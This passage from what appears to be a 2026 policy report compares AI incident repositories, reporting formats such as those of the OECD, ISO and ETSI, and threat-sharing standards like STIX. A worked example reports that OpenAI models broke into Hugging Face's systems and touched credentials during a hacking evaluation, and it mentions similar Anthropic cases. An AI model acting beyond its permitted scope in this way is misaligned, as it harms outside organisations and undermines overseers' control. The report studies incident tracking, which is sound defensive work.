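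Coverage is also uneven. In the data that Agarwal and Nene collected in May 2024, the eight most common sources in the AI Incident Database were all English-language outlets, led by the Guardian. Four named people had submitted about half of the database's incidents. In AIAAIC, nearly 47% of incidents concerned the United States and 2.3% concerned India. Media, entertainment, sports and the arts accounted for 21% of AIAAIC's incidents, and banking and financial services for 4%. If a faulty tool caused trouble at a newspaper in New York and a bank in Mumbai, a repository would be much more likely to record only one of the incidents than both.

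Editors have tried to correct the imbalance, but their searches can create clusters in the data. In the preceding quarter's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton describes searching news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, because AI-generated videos around an election there led him to search back through the local press. Atherton cautions against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to anyone looking for shared causes, since a cluster may only reflect what an editor was reading that month.

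Incident dates are often uncertain in ways that better reporting would not fix. *Lessons for Editors* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and an editor could reasonably record one incident or one for each family. When the date of an event is unknown, the AI Incident Database's editors use the date of a lawsuit, failing that the date of the first public report, and failing that the publication date of their source. Two records of the same event could easily have dates months apart.

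The cause of an incident can be impossible to establish. *Lessons for Editors* notes that even the companies involved may have kept too few logs, or lost them. Public repositories do not have access to the logs that survive. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to infer a developer from a system's style or popularity, and advise using a general class such as "Generative AI developers" when the sources give no name. This protects companies from false accusations, but it also means that the database could include both the hotel's and the insurer's incidents without showing that they involved the same model.

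The rules on scope can also keep related reports out of the database. An incident must involve harm or near harm that an AI system helped to cause. Suppose the cloud company publishes a notice that its lookup tool returned the wrong rows for an hour. Read alone, the notice describes an ordinary software fault, and an editor would probably leave it out. It belongs in the database only as a further report on the hotel's leak, so someone has to link it to the leak before it can be added.

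Near misses can disappear in a similar way, because Atherton and McGregor generally exclude cases in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If a filter stopped a message containing a stranger's medical details, the case would usually get no incident number. If the same filter failed at another firm the next day, the repository would have no record of the earlier near miss.

### The case for open repositories

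The public repositories have flaws, but nothing better exists yet. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University presentation at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, suggested a mandatory federal repository that could collect first-hand reports and investigate them. That would address the lack of logs, but the repository would receive only the reports that the law requires, from the organisations that the law covers. Scams and impersonation are the largest group in Atherton's roundup for May to July, making up 27 of the 148 incidents. The people who run these schemes will not file reports, and their victims may never learn which model produced the fake voice or video.

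Companies' own reports have a different weakness, because companies may leave out information that could be used against them. McGregor argued at the same workshop that accident data is politically difficult because it can be used both to make a product safer and to sue over it. An open repository can add a source without the company's permission. The page for incident 1604 lists OpenAI's two statements alongside a New York Times article reporting that the company had ignored employees who warned about its safety efforts. OpenAI probably wouldn't have included that article in its own report.

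Openness also lets outsiders check how reports are grouped and regroup them for their own purposes. The AI Incident Database publishes weekly copies of its data, which made the MIT tracker possible. Editors keep the full text of each source where they can, which helps if a company later edits its page. They are also supposed to explain any unusual decision about a date or about where one incident ends and another begins, so that researchers who disagree can see the reasoning.

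McGregor described a system of many databases, run by different organisations for different purposes and sharing their data, and listed common data fields among the tasks for NIST. Incident numbers already help a little to connect reports. If Hugging Face, OpenAI and a regulator each wrote "AI Incident Database 1604" on a confidential document, anyone with access to all three would know that they concerned the same break-in, even if the documents disagreed about the dates and the name of the model.

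## What do the OECD, ISO and ETSI reporting formats record?

A reporting format is a fixed list of fields for describing an incident, with permitted values for some of them. The OECD published one in February 2025, and ISO and ETSI have since built on it. All three mainly record the harm, the people affected and the setting in which the AI system was working. This makes incidents easier to count and compare across countries. The formats are much less useful for matching reports from different organisations, because most of the details that could connect two reports are optional and some have no field.

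### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that they thought necessary for understanding an incident, such as details of who is reporting it.

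Seven of the 29 items in the OECD format are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relationship to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The rest are optional, including the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the names of the companies that developed or deployed it. A report can therefore meet the OECD's requirements without any of the basic facts that an editor would compare first when matching incidents.

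The answer formats also make matching harder. Perset and colleagues prefer checkboxes and lists where possible, because predefined answers are easier to compare. But the lists mostly describe the setting and the consequences. A reporter can choose from 14 business functions, 14 AI principles and 15 kinds of critical infrastructure, while the names of the system and the companies are free text. The invented hotel chain could record that its leak happened in customer service, but if it called the model by a nickname and the insurer used the developer's official name for it, software might not recognise that they meant the same model.

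The developer and the deployer also go in one box, for the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. The hotel chain and the insurer could each correctly enter only their own name, which wouldn't show that they use the same developer. No criterion covers the supplier of a tool or a cloud service. A checkbox covers incidents linked to several AI systems interacting, but a lookup tool wouldn't count because it is ordinary software.

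The OECD's own monitor gives each incident an ID number, but the 29 criteria have no equivalent. This is partly understandable, since a repository can number reports as they arrive and a member of the public has no number to supply. It is harder to see why the criteria have no field for a number that somebody else has already assigned. If the hotel chain knew the cloud company's fault number, it would have to put it in the description or under "additional information", where readers might miss it.

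These choices make more sense given the intended readers. The OECD article *From deepfake scams to biased AI* presents the framework mainly as a way for policymakers to compare incidents, find high-risk systems and coordinate their responses. A ministry that wants to know whether AI systems in hospitals are causing more injuries needs the sector, harm and severity of each incident, but not the request number of one faulty lookup.

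The European Commission has tried to align its draft guidance on serious incidents with the OECD framework wherever possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Perset and colleagues expect other bodies to make more of the framework's criteria mandatory where it suits them. They also suggest that some regions may want extra guidelines for collecting information about causes from organisations with privileged access.

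### ISO's working draft

In spring 2025 the OECD presented its framework to the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and asked it to produce an international standard. Work on ISO/IEC 25870 began that July. By May 2026 the working draft had 36 data elements, according to Garris, who edits it. They fall into five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and other. Incident information, the largest category, describes the harm.

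The draft aims to specify a "minimally sufficient" set of elements for describing an incident. One of its guiding principles is backward compatibility with the OECD's framework, so organisations that adopt the OECD's format now should not have to start again. The project has also examined reporting systems for medical devices, consumer products and software flaws, along with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI. Garris sees the standard as complementing such systems. For example, a hospital could report a faulty scanner through the usual channel for medical devices and use ISO's elements to describe the AI inside it.

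According to Garris, the draft sets no threshold for when to report an incident, and it does not say who should report, to whom, how a reporting system should work or who should own it. These omissions matter for matching because two reports have to be submitted somewhere before anyone can compare them. The hotel chain could report its leak to a privacy regulator while the cloud company kept its fault report to itself, and both would be following the standard exactly.

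Standards committees rarely have the power to settle such questions, and the omissions follow from the original proposal. *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, in the version the British standards body BSI published for comment, would give countries flexibility in how they require and respond to reports. The main reason it gives for a standard is that countries will otherwise develop incompatible formats, which would be harder to align later. That seems a sound reason to agree on fields first, even if the rules on who reports take longer.

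According to the proposal, the framework also does not aim to prove that an AI system caused an incident, which would take an investigation by the appropriate authority. An entry such as "direct cause" is therefore the reporter's opinion, and it could be wrong even if two reports share it. Reports of the same event could also differ on this entry.

There is still time to change the standard. ISO's status page showed it at the working-draft stage in June 2026, and it must still go through a committee draft, a draft standard and a final draft before its target publication date of 19 October 2027. Garris names the five categories but doesn't list every element in them. An incident number and the numbers of related reports would fit naturally under administrative information.

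### ETSI's directory and incident record

In March 2026, ETSI published the first two parts of a specification called AI Common Incident Expression. Part 1 helps people find repositories, and Part 2 is a form for describing an incident.

Part 1 defines a short directory entry with seven fields. Five are required: the version of the format, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. The other two are for access restrictions and any further information. An entry for the AI Incident Database would give its type as "repository", followed by its name, web address and contact details. The access field could be left blank, which means the resource is public. For a confidential exchange through which member companies share evidence, the access field could be "members only".

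A directory can also list other directories. Software could start from one directory, follow it to others and build a catalogue of repositories without a central body to run it. ETSI took this design from Global CVE, a decentralised system for naming software flaws. ETSI chose a loose arrangement because it had found three groups with different needs: independent collectors of incident reports, governments with their own repositories, and AI companies dealing with security weaknesses. It also found that people working on AI safety wanted different information from people working on AI security. Each group can keep its own format and still tell the others that its records exist.

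This would solve only the first step of a real problem. Suppose a privacy regulator holds the hotel chain's report and a security organisation holds the cloud company's. An investigator could find both repositories through the directory, but would then have to search each separately, because Part 1 does not define a common way to query them. ETSI describes five activities involved in sharing cybersecurity information: structuring it, discovering it, agreeing on trust and policy, requesting and supplying it, and protecting its integrity. Parts 1 and 2 deal mostly with structure and discovery.

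ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the incident form, which has 30 fields, made up of the OECD's 29 criteria and one for the version of the format. Eight fields are required, made up of the OECD's seven required criteria and the version. Two of the eight, severity and harm type, are specifically about harm. As in the OECD's framework, the product, the developer and the date are optional, and the first two are free text.

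ETSI left three entries out of the lists it copied from the OECD. Its severity options include "incident" twice and omit "disaster", the OECD's highest grade. Its list of tasks omits "content generation", which would describe the AI behind a fake video or a cloned voice. Its options for quantifying harm omit the number of people affected. An annex to the same document reproduces the OECD's table with all three entries, so these look like mistakes. A reporter can write in the missing values, but the repository's operators would then have to match "disaster" in one report's free text to the same option selected in another.

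A second annex sets out the form for software in JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. As printed, it has missing commas, unclosed quotation marks and placeholders where web addresses should be, so a program could not read it without repairs. The main text lets a reporter select several types of harm or write in another, but the annex allows only one value from the list. Read literally, the annex would also reject the submitter's name, because that field accepts only labels such as "AI system user". A competent programmer could fix these problems in an afternoon, but two organisations might fix them differently and produce incompatible records.

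The more serious gap is that neither the main text nor the annex has a field for an incident's identifier or for related records. Part 1 defines a term for the identifier, an "alphanumeric string that uniquely identifies an AI Incident", but neither part specifies who would assign it or where it would go. Part 1 also defines extra data that can enrich an existing record. The cloud company could use this to attach its lookup log to the hotel chain's report without filing a separate incident, but without an identifier it has no standard way to indicate which report the log belongs to.

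Some of this may come in Part 3, a "security container" that both published parts mention. Part 3 does not seem to be out yet, as the responsible committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, listed Parts 1 and 2 in June 2026 but not Part 3. For now, anyone using ETSI's format to report a break-in by AI agents has to fill in the general form.

### Two records of the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in of July 2026 is a useful test of the form because the accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI are known to describe the same incident. The table gives hypothetical entries for the most informative fields, based on what Hugging Face knew when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July and what OpenAI said when it accepted responsibility on 21 July.

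| Field in ETSI's form | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title (required) | Security incident at Hugging Face | AI models broke into Hugging Face during a test | Only on the name Hugging Face |
| Description (required) | Unidentified AI agents broke in and touched credentials | Our models broke in during a hacking evaluation | Partly |
| System's relationship to the incident (required) | Direct cause; possibly intentional misuse | Direct cause | Partly |
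| Submitter (required) | Hugging Face, affected stakeholder | OpenAI, developer | No |
| Supporting material (required) | Link to its own disclosure | Link to its own announcement | No |
| Severity (required) | Incident | Incident or serious incident | Possibly |
| Harm type (required) | Economic/property | Economic/property | Yes |
| Date of first occurrence | 11 July | 11 July, or earlier if it includes activity on its own network | Possibly |
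| AI product | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | No |
| Developer or deployer | Unknown | OpenAI | No |
| Affected parties | Business | Business | Yes |
| Business function | Information security | Research and development | No |
| Autonomy level | High | High | Yes |

The remaining required field, the version, would match only because both companies used the same form. Apart from that, the two records would clearly agree only on the type of harm, the affected parties and the level of autonomy, and those three entries would also fit many other break-ins.

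The form could easily lead to the wrong match. Anthropic's cases from the same month also involved a developer's models getting into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. A record of one of those cases would probably have the same entries as OpenAI's for the system's relationship to the incident, the submitter's role, the type of harm, the affected parties, the business function and the level of autonomy. Software that counted matching categories would then rate OpenAI's record as more similar to Anthropic's than to Hugging Face's, even though OpenAI and Hugging Face describe the same event. This is a general problem with linked reports, because a developer and an affected party see the same incident from opposite sides and use different categories, while two developers with similar accidents use similar ones.

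The name "Hugging Face" is the best clue that the two records match, and a person who read both would connect them immediately. But OpenAI could include the name only because the companies had already worked out the match. The form has no field for the credentials, server name and storage account that connected their investigations, so these would have to go in the description or the optional box for additional information.

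Other fields depend on what the reporter believes at the time. On 16 July Hugging Face was considering whether someone had broken a commercial model's safeguards, so it might reasonably have selected "overreliance and intentional misuse". Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that six days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Hugging Face would then have had good reason to change its answer, although the facts of the break-in were the same.

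Severity is just as uncertain, because whether a break-in that exposed credentials counts as an incident or a serious incident depends on how much damage each company thinks it did. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* summarises an earlier ETSI plan that paired the incident format with a common scoring system, but neither published part has one. Even with a good scoring system, the two companies might have scored the break-in differently on the first day, because Hugging Face knew what the agents had reached and OpenAI knew what they were looking for.

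Corrections would also be hard to track. Once OpenAI had come forward, Hugging Face would presumably want to submit a new record naming the product and developer. A repository could not use the version field to recognise it as an update, because that field gives the version of ETSI's format, not of the report. OpenAI described its unreleased model in three different ways between July and August, so it might have submitted three records. The repository could then hold five records of one break-in, two from Hugging Face and three from OpenAI, with no field showing which were current.

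The existing form allows a partial remedy. Supporting material is a required field, and ETSI prefers it to contain a permanent link. If OpenAI had added a link to Hugging Face's disclosure alongside the link to its own announcement, a repository could have connected the two records by comparing web addresses. Encouraging reporters to add such links would take almost no effort. Someone must recognise the match first, but others would not have to discover it again.

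### CSET's list for mandatory reports

CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes nine components for legally required incident reports: the type of event, the type of harm, the mechanism of harm, the severity, technical information, context, the organisations and people involved, the response, and the ethical impact. It appeared a month before the OECD's framework, and ETSI cites it. Several details within these components would make matching incidents easier than the OECD's criteria do.

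The most useful difference is probably that CSET separates companies by role, asking for details of the provider, the operator and the deployer, where the OECD and ETSI have a single box. The hotel chain's report would then have to name the model's developer as well as the chain itself. If the insurer's report did the same, a regulator could see that the two leaks had a developer in common and ask whether the model was at fault. The cloud company might still be missing, because the supplier of a lookup tool doesn't clearly fit any of the three roles.

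CSET's list also includes an end date, so matching can test whether reported periods overlap. The two accounts of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face case give different start dates, but both end on 13 July. An overlap test would have kept them together as a possible match, along with Hugging Face's own dates. Overlap is more useful for avoiding a mistaken rejection than for confirming a match, because many unrelated incidents happen in any given week.

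CSET suggests recording the city and state as well as the country. This would help match reports about a robot that hits a bus shelter, but would help much less with agents that run in one country and break into servers in another. CSET's list also includes whether the people affected were users of the system. In the hotel case, this would help distinguish the guest who asked about late checkout from the guest whose address the agent disclosed.

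The technical information goes further than anything in the OECD's or ETSI's formats. Developers would have to submit a system card and a model card, which describe how a system or model works and what it is for, and a datasheet about the training data. The cards could help an investigator find a shared cause, for example by showing that two products use the same model. But they are general descriptions, so they would not record a setting that the hotel chain changed on Monday morning, or what the lookup tool returned at 14:02.

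CSET's proposal also differs in that it would require organisations to report near misses, while leaving other hazards to voluntary reporting. If one firm's filter stopped a leak and another firm's filter missed a similar one, both firms would have to report, and an investigator could ask why only one filter worked.

Even this longer list has no incident number and no field for related reports. Hugging Face could not have completed it on 16 July either, since it did not know who the provider was. Dixon and Frase accept that some information will only emerge later, and recommend an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, similar to the US National Transportation Safety Board. An agency with the power to obtain both companies' logs could match reports by comparing the logs directly, even if the answers on the two forms did not agree. But it could investigate only a small share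 of incidents, and would still need a way to identify which reports might be related.

### What the formats can match, and why they are short

The OECD and ETSI formats are the most useful for finding duplicates, because they have fields for the date, country, company and type of harm. But if reporters complete only the required fields, a repository has to match reports mainly by title and description.

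An investigator could also use the formats to find incidents that may share a cause, by searching for reports that name the same product or that link the incident to the model or its training data. The optional field for steps to reproduce the incident may be the most useful for this purpose. If the insurer described how to make its agent send the wrong file, the hotel chain could try the same steps on its own agent. Reproducing the error would be much better evidence of a shared cause than two reports that mention the same model. The formats still don't capture tools and cloud services, so a fault in the lookup tool would probably appear as unrelated failures by several AI products.

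The formats provide almost no way to connect related reports except a place to paste a link. The hotel chain and the cloud company would fill in nearly every field differently, and the formats have no dedicated field for the request number they share.

The formats are short mainly because long forms discourage people from reporting. Perset and colleagues want anyone to be able to report an incident, and made only some of the criteria mandatory to simplify the process. CSET cites research on patient-safety reporting to argue that practical, adaptable classifications attract more reports than sophisticated ones. ETSI hopes to bridge "highly diverse" communities, which would be difficult if its form required dozens of fields that only some of them could complete. These are good reasons, since a guest who has lost money to a fraudster does not know the model's version and would probably give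 up on a form that required it.

But they do not justify every omission. A guest could easily skip an optional field for the numbers of related reports, and the hotel chain would have a proper place to enter the cloud company's fault number. The argument also applies much less to a developer, which knows exactly which version was running. CSET suggests a shorter form for the public than for companies, and Perset and colleagues allow other bodies to add mandatory criteria. ETSI's form already records whether the submitter is a developer, a user or an affected party. A regulator could use that answer to require OpenAI, but not Hugging Face, to give the product's version.

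## Can cybersecurity's formats for sharing threat information describe AI incidents?

Cybersecurity's formats can describe break-ins by AI agents well. Since 2012, security teams have had standard formats for the kind of technical detail that connected Hugging Face's investigation with OpenAI's. These formats describe incidents without an attacker much less well. Studies of ordinary cyberattacks show that even organisations with a good format share information late and unevenly, and leave a lot out.

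### How security teams link attacks

An attacker who breaks into several companies often reuses a server, an email address or a malicious file. If the first victim shares that detail as an indicator, others can search their logs for it. For a file, they usually search for its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Two companies with the same hash know they received the same file, and neither has to show it to the other.

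Attackers can easily switch servers or alter a file, so indicators soon go out of date. Analysts therefore also compare behaviour, such as the techniques an intruder used and the software they left behind. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, tested how distinctive this behaviour is, starting with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Only 52 of its 152 groups, or 34%, had used a technique that the catalogue linked to no other group. For software, the share was 73% in ATT&CK but 24% in Malpedia, a broader collection covering 800 groups. The researchers then combined both sources and added the software flaws that each group had exploited and more techniques from published reports, but 64% of groups still had nothing unique to them. Some of these groups may have distinctive habits that nobody has written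 up, but an investigator working from the same reports could not use those habits to identify them.

### One indicator, two sightings

*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes STIX, or Structured Threat Information Expression, as the de facto standard for sharing threat information. MITRE introduced it in 2012, and the standards body OASIS standardised a simpler second version in 2017. STIX 2.1 describes an attack as a set of objects, such as indicators, attackers, techniques, malware and the organisations affected. Relationship objects connect them, for example to record that an attacker uses a particular technique. A special relationship object, called a sighting, records that somebody saw what another object describes.

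OASIS's *Sighting of an Indicator* gives an example with two technology companies. One finds a malicious web address on its network and shares it as an indicator. The other searches for the address, finds it and records a sighting.

The invented hotel chain and insurer could do the same. Suppose an outside AI agent breaks into the hotel chain's booking system and sends copied files to a server. The hotel chain shares the server's network address, and the insurer finds that address in its own logs. The table shows the three STIX objects in simplified form. Real ones have long random identifiers and full timestamps.

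| STIX field | Indicator | Hotel chain's sighting | Insurer's sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | indicator--1 | sighting--1 | sighting--2 |
| `created_by_ref` (author) | Hotel chain | Hotel chain | Insurer |
| `pattern` (what to look for) | `[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']` | – | – |
| `sighting_of_ref` (what somebody saw) | – | indicator--1 | indicator--1 |
| `where_sighted_refs` (who saw it) | – | Hotel chain | Insurer |
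| `first_seen` | – | 3 August, 02:10 | 5 August, 23:41 |
| `count` | – | 12 | 3 |

Both sightings contain the indicator's identifier, so software can connect them without comparing the companies' descriptions. STIX also has standard relationships for marking one object as a duplicate of another or as related to it, and a field for the author's confidence. OASIS tests whether different products can exchange indicators, sightings, confidence levels and opinions on other people's claims. The AI incident forms have nothing equivalent.

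The match in the table shows only that both networks communicated with the same address. Two customers may have rented the server in the same week, and the insurer's three connections could be harmless. As with the shared credentials in July 2026, a second or third detail in common would make coincidence much less likely.

STIX needs other tools to move data between organisations. TAXII, a companion protocol, lets members fetch objects from a shared store or receive new ones automatically. MISP is an open-source platform where one organisation creates an event and others can add indicators to it. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) notes that each member can use and supply data.

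The Traffic Light Protocol labels information by how far recipients may share it. Red is for the named recipients only, amber for their organisation and clients who need to know, green for the wider community, and clear for anyone. A book chapter from the technical publisher Packt describes it as a protocol for people more than for automated systems. The protocol depends on trust, since the label doesn't stop a recipient from forwarding a red message.

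### How well the sharing works

In threat-sharing communities, a few members usually supply most of the data. Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats*, studied a MISP community of 1,908 organisations run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Ten organisations had contributed 66.62% of its 39,639 events. About 75% had contributed nothing that the whole community could see, though some may have shared within private groups. Members finished describing threats faster when more organisations were taking part, which suggests that wider participation helps. However, this is only a correlation, and members had marked just 57% of events as complete.

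A large membership does not guarantee new evidence either. *Helping hands* tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community with over 4,000 members, and found that it mostly collected information the security industry already had. Members submitted suspicious domains, but many failed an automatic check against VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus tools. The check kept false alarms low, but the coalition's blocklist became less focused on the pandemic-related threats that had prompted the effort. An exchange for AI incidents would face the same difficulty, because the first report of a new kind of agent behaviour won't resemble anything in a database of known cases.

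The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing service shows how fragile a sharing scheme can be. DHS OIG (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the service had gained participants in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress on quality. Defense One (2022) reported that most of its indicators lacked enough context to act on. A later audit found that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to The Record, and that indicator sharing had dropped by 93%. CISA, which runs the service, attributed part of this drop to one federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA still had no final plan for the service in September 2025.

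A common format doesn't prevent duplicates. Jin and colleagues collected about six million STIX objects that ten public sources shared between October 2014 and April 2023. On average, 37.89% of a provider's objects were duplicates within its own data, and the worst provider had 68.74%. Only 4.10% were duplicates across providers.

Producers also used few of STIX's features. More than 90% of the objects were malware signatures and web addresses. Over half of the indicators gave their information as narrative text, and only 0.09% included a rule that software could use to detect an attack. Of the entries about attackers, 19% contained incorrect information. Adding a field for related incidents to the AI forms would therefore help only if reporters filled it in correctly.

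Shared threat records often omit software versions, as AI incident reports do. *AutoSUT* (2026) examined the public ATT&CK data in STIX format and showed that several software set-ups could fit the same record of an attack. The original reports and private feeds may contain more detail, but a program that reads only the structured fields can't identify which version the attacker exploited.

Providers share some types of evidence faster than others. Jin and colleagues found that providers shared about 72% of web addresses no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, while malware signatures took much longer. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed six critical software flaws from 2023 across 16 providers. The first indicators appeared between 2 and 30 days after each flaw became public. The 30-day wait was for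 a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The first batch for that flaw contained only 44% of the addresses that providers would eventually list, so a company that searched its logs only once, when that batch appeared, would have missed more than half of them. Five days later, providers had listed 98%.

*Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang et al., 2026) reports an experiment that shows where some of the delay arises. The researchers sent harmless but suspicious-looking files to 30 security vendors. Each file contacted a unique web domain when somebody ran it, so the researchers could follow it from one vendor to the next. Two-thirds of the vendors analysed their file, nearly always within 30 minutes, but only 17% shared what they found, and some of those took hours or days. Each file also created a second one, and vendors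 often lost the connection between the two when they passed them on. The hotel chain's report would likewise lose its connection to the cloud company's fault if it reached a regulator without the fault number.

Vendors also see different parts of the problem. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attackers, victims and indicators from 13,308 public reports covering two decades. They found that vendors concentrated on particular regions and industries, and that their information usually overlapped little. The small overlap makes a second source useful, but it also makes matching harder, because the hotel chain and the insurer can discover a common attacker only if their evidence reaches the same place.

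### MITRE's exchange for AI incidents

In October 2024, MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing, which applies this approach to attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report through a public website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community that receives anonymised data. According to Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, MITRE based its reports on a STIX 2.1 bundle, a package of STIX objects, so that they would fit existing security standards. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues consider it vital to share information about the AI components and users affected, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

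It is hard to tell from public documents whether the exchange has matched any incidents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE centre that runs the project, invites organisations to join the platform in its *2025 Impact Report* but gives no count of incidents, recipients or matches. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the wider project had added more than 45 techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and had helped to produce a first rapid report on an emerging threat. It does not mention how many of the case studies, if any, began as confidential reports.

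The project's public work has focused more on how attacks happen than on matching reports. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE studied incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to find the techniques that attackers depend on most. Defenders can use the findings to decide which techniques to block first. The findings would help match incidents only if the techniques were distinctive, and the figures from Saha and colleagues give little reason to think they are.

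Without a published count, outsiders can't tell whether the platform has received five reports or five hundred. The trusted community may have made matches that it has to keep confidential, but after two years it could reasonably publish the number of reports received, which would reveal very little about anybody.

### What carries over to AI

If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both used STIX in July 2026, Hugging Face could have shared the server name as an indicator, labelled amber, through a restricted TAXII feed. This would have helped only if OpenAI had been in the group receiving the feed and had thought to search its own research network. Companies normally use indicators to look for intruders, but OpenAI would have had to look for an attack that started inside the company.

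File hashes also work for AI incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the hashes of malicious model files that security researchers found on Hugging Face, and a network address associated with those files. Any company that had downloaded one of the files could identify it from its hash.

An exact hash no longer matches after even the smallest change to a file. Saha and colleagues found 522 report addresses that both ATT&CK and Malpedia cited, but only 80 downloaded reports had identical hashes. Advertisements and other changing parts of a web page were enough to give two copies different hashes. To find slightly altered models, Krawczyk and colleagues therefore suggest hashes that give similar files similar codes. These hashes could also produce false matches, because developers often build on the same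 open-weight model, and their models may resemble one another for that reason alone.

Malicious prompts are harder to search for because an attacker can reword one and keep its effect. A search for the exact words would miss the new version, while a search for similar meaning might also return harmless questions. Existing collections offer limited help. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an evaluation of datasets of prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in text that a model reads. One dataset of 602,000 samples was among those not recommended, partly because it has no labels to separate attacks from harmless text.

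A model's behaviour can also vary between runs. If the hotel chain shared a prompt that had made its agent leak a record, the insurer might try it once, see nothing wrong and conclude too soon that its own agent was safe. A useful sighting would record the number of attempts as well as the number of leaks, for example three leaks in 200 attempts, but STIX's `count` field can hold only the number of leaks.

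Behaviour may be even less useful for attributing AI incidents than for attributing attacks by humans, because two agents built on the same model could take similar steps even when unrelated people run them. Investigators might be able to use the similarity to trace a shared cause to the model, but not to identify who was responsible.

Many AI incidents have no attacker. The hotel chain's original leak began with a guest's ordinary question, so there is no hostile server or file to search for. The nearest thing to an indicator would be a lookup that returned a different customer from the one requested. The cloud company could share this sign, and the insurer could search its logs for it. STIX's own pattern language can't express it directly, because the language compares observed values with fixed ones, such as a network address, rather than with each other. However, STIX indicators can include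 rules in other languages, so a programmer could write the rule in one of those.

Describing the harm is a bigger problem. STIX 2.1 has an object for incidents, but it is a placeholder with little more than a name and a description, so organisations have to add their own fields for severity or the people affected. Some harms also don't show up in any single event. Evidence of bias like that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal comes from comparing many decisions, each of which may look normal on its own.

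### Separate reports or one format

*When it comes to AI incidents*, an OECD article that does not necessarily represent the organisation's official view, argues that safety and security reports need different handling. In its example, a face-recognition camera has a safety problem if it systematically fails to recognise people with certain features, and a security problem if people alter their features to hide from it. To respond to the security problem, a team needs to know how easily others could repeat the trick, how widely known it is and which other products use the same component. The OECD's reporting format leaves these details out.

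The article also argues that there is little reason not to warn everyone about a weakness attackers already know, but that publishing the details of a little-known weakness before a repair is ready could cause more attacks. Requiring detailed attack documentation also makes little sense for a report about discrimination or an injury from a robot. The article proposes either adding security fields to the OECD's format or flagging security incidents and handling them in a parallel, compatible process. It also recommends a clear route from one process to the other, because an apparent accident may reveal an exploitable weakness.

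In May 2026, NIST's *AI Incident Management* set out plans for two separate workstreams, one on cybersecurity attacks against AI and one on AI misuse and malfunction. The boundary between them will be difficult to draw. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, points out that AI can play different roles in a security incident, including as the target of an attack and as a tool for deceiving people.

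The main argument for a single point of entry is that reporters often don't know what kind of incident they have. FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues' reporting system, accepts reports of flaws, security vulnerabilities and incidents through one form. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the answers to the form's first two questions determine which path the report takes, so the reporter doesn't have to choose a category.

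The events of 2026 support this approach. Under NIST's division of the guidance, Hugging Face might have consulted the part on cyberattacks and OpenAI the part on malfunctions, although they were dealing with the same break-in. Services Australia likewise first treated the Medicare incident as a vulnerability report.

The OECD article proposes a common set of fields for all reports, while FLARE-AI routes different reports differently. They differ mainly on when somebody has to classify the incident. For matching, it seems safer to classify late, because the first label is so often wrong. Secrecy is a good reason to restrict who sees certain details, but it doesn't require a separate format. STIX lets a sender put different restrictions on different objects in one package, so a regulator could read about the harm to a hotel guest while only security staff could see how to reproduce the leak.

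## Can AI flaws be given shared names, as software flaws are?

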